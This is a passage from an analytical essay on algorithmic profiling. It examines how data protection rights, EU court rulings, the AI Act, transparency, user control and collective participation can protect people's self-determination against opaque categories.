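Brown's question is partly different from Milano and Prunkl's. Brown asks whether people can find out who they are, while Milano and Prunkl ask whether people can find out what others are doing to them. The same feed could help with the first and hinder the second. House might learn from her recommendations that she is attracted to women, but never discover that the same apps were showing her worse-paid jobs than they showed to men.

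## What rights to see, correct or refuse a category can protect

Ellie House could search eight platforms' records for a label because data protection law lets people ask companies for a copy of their data. Europeans can also demand corrections and object to some kinds of profiling. Lawmakers designed these rights mainly to control what organisations do with a person's own data, so the rights work less well against conclusions about that person that a program draws from other people's data.

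### The German census judgment

Informational self-determination is the legal idea closest to the self-determination that philosophers discuss. Germany's constitutional court recognised it in a case about a census. A 1982 law required West Germans to answer questions, including about their religion, job and housing, or be fined. It also let officials check some answers against the population registers and pass individual records, without names, to other public bodies.

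The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the census questions but struck down most of the rules on checking and sharing the records. It ruled that people have, in principle, a right to decide whether to disclose their personal data and how others may use it.

They reasoned that computers can store facts about someone indefinitely and combine them into a profile that the person cannot check. People who do not know what others know about them find it hard to plan freely. If they fear that someone will record unconventional behaviour, they will avoid it, for example by staying away from a demonstration. This harms their own development and also democracy, which needs citizens willing to take part.

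According to this argument, people who cannot see how they are classified will act to fit in as a result. The argument applies even if nobody misreads them and their self-concept stays the same. Its least certain step is the prediction that they will conform. In experiments by Goergen and colleagues, participants described themselves differently when they expected an algorithm to assess them, which gives the prediction some support. But people who want to impress an assessor have a stronger motive to adapt than people who merely know that a record exists.

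The Federal Constitutional Court also limited the right. Personal data reflect people's dealings with one another, so nobody has absolute control over the facts about themselves. The state may demand data for an overriding public interest if a law sets out the conditions clearly and goes no further than necessary. The judges considered only data that the state compels people to give. If the same right applied to the video site, Dev could decide what happened to Dev's own viewing record but not to Ana's, which was the source of the 9 for camping.

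### What EU law gives a profiled person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both companies and public bodies. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their data. Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. Under Article 21, a company must stop profiling someone for direct marketing once that person objects. People can object to some other profiling only for reasons that relate to their own situation, and the organisation may continue if it has compelling grounds.

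Article 22 limits decisions that a program makes without human involvement, if they have legal effects or affect people about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

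Credit agencies used to argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only supplied scores. The German agency SCHUFA scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. It told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise applicants could get no explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the agency calculated the score.

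The SCHUFA ruling does not ban credit scores. The three exceptions still apply, and a lender that gives real weight to other evidence may fall outside the rule.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand, not just a complicated formula. The judges suggested that an organisation might explain how far different data would have changed the result. Nadia could then learn that even a perfect payment record would not have got her the loan.

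These rights were still in force in late 2026, although the European Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft appeared to drop the Commission's changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The definition matters because these rights cover only personal data. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, this position keeps the existing definition, but the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

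Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as an image of someone's face, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for some dataset labelling and some police work. The list does not include gender or age, so the ban would not stop a city from using ticket machines like Berlin's. It also would not stop a program from guessing someone's sexuality from the films they watch, because a viewing history is not biometric data. However, the GDPR separately restricts the use of data that reveal sexual orientation.

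The Act's ban on social scoring applies to systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A score is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. A landlord who rejected tenants because of a score based on their dating profiles would probably break this rule. A lender that scores people on their loan payments would not normally break it, even if it gave Nadia's own payments very little weight.

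In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. It banned systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It also postponed the rules for many "high-risk" systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists AI for employment, education and credit assessment among the systems affected. The amendment also allows more organisations to use sensitive data, such as people's race, to look for bias if no other data would work and they delete it afterwards. This will help auditors who need to know each person's group.

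### Which right helps with which harm

| Right | Harm it could reduce | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Being unable to see how one is classified | The profile means nothing to the person who reads it |
| Correction | Being misread by others | The category makes no claim that could be false |
| Objection or refusal | Acting to fit the category | Refusing costs money or looks suspicious |
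| Human review | Being misread by others | The reviewer makes the same mistake, or a new one |
| A ban | All four, for the uses it covers | The category or the kind of data is not on the list |

None of these rights deals directly with people coming to see themselves as a label describes them. An objection may stop the adverts that suggest the label, but a person who has already accepted it may see no reason to object.

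Correction works best when both sides agree on what would make the label true, as with a date of birth, and is less useful against a prediction. In an example from the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a computer at a doctor's surgery puts a patient in a group that is likely to get heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never gets it, because it was only a probability.

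Nadia could therefore have a wrongly recorded missed payment removed from her file, but she could not correct the group average of 30%, which is true of the borrowers it describes. Dev has even less to correct, since group 4,117 has no name that could describe Dev wrongly. The man who spent two years looking after his father could add a statement explaining the gap in his career, but it would not help him if the program that selects job adverts cannot take reasons into account.

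A right to refuse can lose its value when other people give up theirs. Suppose four drivers cost their insurer an average of £200, £400, £600 and £800 a year, and each pays £500. The insurer offers to charge drivers their own expected cost if they accept a tracking device. The first two accept because they will save money. The other two cost £700 on average, so the insurer raises their price to £700. The third driver now accepts the device and pays £600. The fourth can still refuse, but the insurer can infer from the refusal that this driver costs £800, and charges that amount.

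These drivers could refuse tracking, but doing so soon became expensive for everyone except the worst risk, who gained nothing by it. The GDPR partly addresses this problem, because it does not treat consent as free if people cannot refuse without suffering for it, but companies can often justify profiling on grounds other than consent. A right to refuse would protect these drivers better if the law also stopped the insurer from charging more to those who used it, though the first driver would then have to go on subsidising the others.

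### The transparency dilemma

People need to see a label before they can contest it, but any right of access carries the risk that they will adopt the label or act on it. Borrowers in Bauer and Gill's study, for example, repaid less after seeing an unfavourable score.

In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson showed people what an AI could infer about them. More than 250 participants tried a new social network without knowing that the study was about profiling. They wrote posts and liked posts by other users, who were actually bots. The researchers then explained that AI models could infer personal details from this activity, and offered participants a report on what a model had concluded about them.

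Most participants said they would think more carefully about what their online behaviour might reveal. Yu and colleagues regard this as a success because they wanted to raise awareness. But the German judges worried about people behaving cautiously because someone might draw conclusions about them. Caution protects someone who stops posting their address, but it may harm someone who stops discussing an unpopular opinion. The participants reported only what they expected to do, so the study does not show which change is more common.

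How an organisation discloses a label may matter as much as whether it does. Suppose the video site puts "outdoor enthusiast" on Dev's settings page. This is easy for the company and gives Dev something to dispute. But Dev cannot tell where the label came from and may think the company has discovered something about Dev's character. A bare label also doesn't show how uncertain it is. In a preliminary test by Yu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right age band out of five for the writers of single Reddit posts only 41% of the time.

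The site could also explain that Dev has never watched a camping video, but likes the same cookery and gardening videos as a user who enjoys camping. That might stop Dev from taking the label personally, just as an advert supposedly based on age and gender had no extra effect on Summers and colleagues' students. Reasons that mention other people, like the explanations Brown wants feeds to include, could therefore protect a person's self-concept. Reasons based on the person's own behaviour might make a label more convincing, which is harmless if the behaviour supports it.

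Companies object that giving reasons exposes trade secrets and helps people game the system. The second objection is sometimes valid, because Nadia could change where she shops to join a better group without becoming more likely to repay. But a lender that gave more weight to her own payments would risk less by explaining her score.

The third possibility is to let users control the label. Wang and Pea (2024), in *Algorithmic Autonomy in Data-Driven AI*, want people to see how programs profile them and to control the profiling. Dev could then delete "outdoor enthusiast" or replace it with "cook". This works well for a feed, where nobody else relies on the label, but a lender cannot let borrowers choose their own risk scores. Control also takes effort, and in Engelmann and colleagues' survey, many more users wanted the power to correct a profile than felt motivated to use it. Deleting the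 label would achieve nothing if the program still treated Dev as Ana's nearest neighbour.

Feeds should therefore give users both reasons for their category and control over it. When others have to rely on the label, as with a loan or an age check, the person labelled needs reasons and a chance to offer evidence. Under either arrangement, people may still adopt the label. Secrecy carries the same risk when people guess their category from their adverts, and it gives them no explanation they could check.

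### Systems that people can repurpose

Delacroix and Veale (2019), in *Smart Technologies and Our Sense of Self*, doubt that rights to information can solve the problem. These rights usually help people only after they have been profiled, and only if they stop to reflect on it, which constant personalisation may make less likely. It is also unclear when to use them, because a person's habits may change over years without any single decision to challenge.

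Their deeper objection is that even a perfectly accurate and open profile could do harm. They think people develop a sense of self through a continual "to-and-fro" between what happens to them and what they make of it. For example, a father who wants to be patient but gets angry with his children may learn something about himself if he notices the conflict. A smart home that detected his rising anger and removed the cause would give him a calmer evening, but he would lose the chance to learn. Over time, he might become the person the profile predicted.

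Technology of this kind was already under development when they wrote. Amazon had patented a voice assistant that could detect whether someone sounded ill or upset. In the patent's example, the assistant offers a chicken soup recipe to a woman who seems unwell.

Delacroix and Veale suggest that invisible optimisation could eventually count as "social cruelty", a term from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni that also covers torture and slavery. This is hard to accept, because Sangiovanni's definition involves using someone's vulnerability to attack or destroy their ability to maintain a sense of self. The father can still switch off the system or lose his temper about something else, which a slave is not free to do. The argument about lost opportunities to learn does not depend on the comparison.

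A browser extension called Balancer tried to make people reflect by showing a stick figure whose load tipped to one side if they read mainly left-wing or mainly right-wing news, but it had only a small effect on what they read. Recommenders can also include surprises to prompt reflection, but designers usually choose ones they expect users to enjoy. Such surprises rest on another prediction of the user's tastes and treat those tastes as fixed.

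Delacroix and Veale would rather have designers build systems that people can adapt to their own purposes, and judge a system partly by how many different uses people find for it. For example, one experimental news recommender showed users a map of their contacts and let them move each contact closer or further away to change that contact's influence. On a similar map, Dev could push Ana away to get rid of the tents, or bring Ben closer to find out what runners watch, without having to accept or correct any description of Dev.

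This approach suits opaque categories because it does not require them to have names. It also addresses Leuenberger's worry about lost skills, since users have to keep making choices. But Delacroix and Veale concede that it may conflict with accuracy, and that many people want personalisation because it saves them effort. Someone who opens an app to relax may never use the map. The approach also offers little to Nadia, who wants the lender to change its decision and has no use for its model. It therefore suits feeds and household devices better than loans, jobs or public services.

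### A collective say in how categories are made

Designers still choose the categories when a profile is corrected or a feed is adapted. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used "self-determination" in a more political sense, to mean people's ability to take part in deciding the conditions under which they act. Its opposite is domination, which exists when others can interfere arbitrarily in someone's choices, even if they never do.

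Naudts (2024) applies these ideas to profiling in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*. A platform that can change its algorithm at will has power over its users even while they are happy with their feeds. Rights of access and correction do not remove this power, because the company still decides which categories exist and what they are for. Somebody has to decide which qualities are ideal in a category like "the ideal applicant", even though it sounds like a fact about people. On this view, the people affected by such a category should have a say in that decision.

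Young held that only social groups can suffer oppression, by which she meant lasting and systematic disadvantage. Naudts agrees that people whom a program has grouped together are not usually a social group. They can still suffer domination, so group 4,117 would have a claim to be heard even though it fails Appiah's test for a social identity. This view recognises that people who receive unwanted adverts lack power, without treating every such advert as oppression.

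Boston's Street Bump app shows what can go wrong when nobody consults the people affected. The app used the sensors in residents' phones to detect damaged roads. Poorer residents were less likely to own smartphones, and in some places as few as 16% of older people had one, so the data missed many of those with the fewest resources. Collecting more data does not always solve this problem, because people such as sex workers and political dissidents may have good reasons to avoid being recorded. Naudts argues that a society should take account of their interests without requiring them to give up their data.

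He recommends that legislators set the general rules instead of leaving them to industry, that organisations record who made which decisions, and that communities take part in design and be able to argue that a system should not exist. But he warns of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people and then ignores them or uses their ideas without rewarding them. Many people have no time to take part. Consultation about one system may also leave the rest of the digital environment unchanged.

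Opaque categories make participation harder still. People whom an algorithm places in a category such as "group 4,117" do not know about one another, and the group may have different members next month. Someone would have to act for them, and charities can already use the GDPR to bring complaints on people's behalf. Delacroix and Veale discuss a possible method that the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt calls counter-profiling, which means studying the organisations that profile people by mining data about what those organisations do. Many people could request their data and pool the copies to work out how a system treats them. This could reveal differences in treatment that two friends comparing their screens would miss.

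A collective say could also leave some individuals worse off. Suppose Nadia's lender let its 100 borrowers vote on how much weight to give group averages. If 80 of them belonged to groups that usually pay on time, they might vote for a high weight to get cheaper loans, and Nadia would lose 80 to 20. Young answered that democracy requires people to listen to one another and be open to persuasion, and Naudts would give disadvantaged groups more resources to make themselves heard. Neither measure guarantees that the 80 would change their minds. Naudts therefore wants individuals to keep the right to contest decisions, partly because people do not always share their groups' views.
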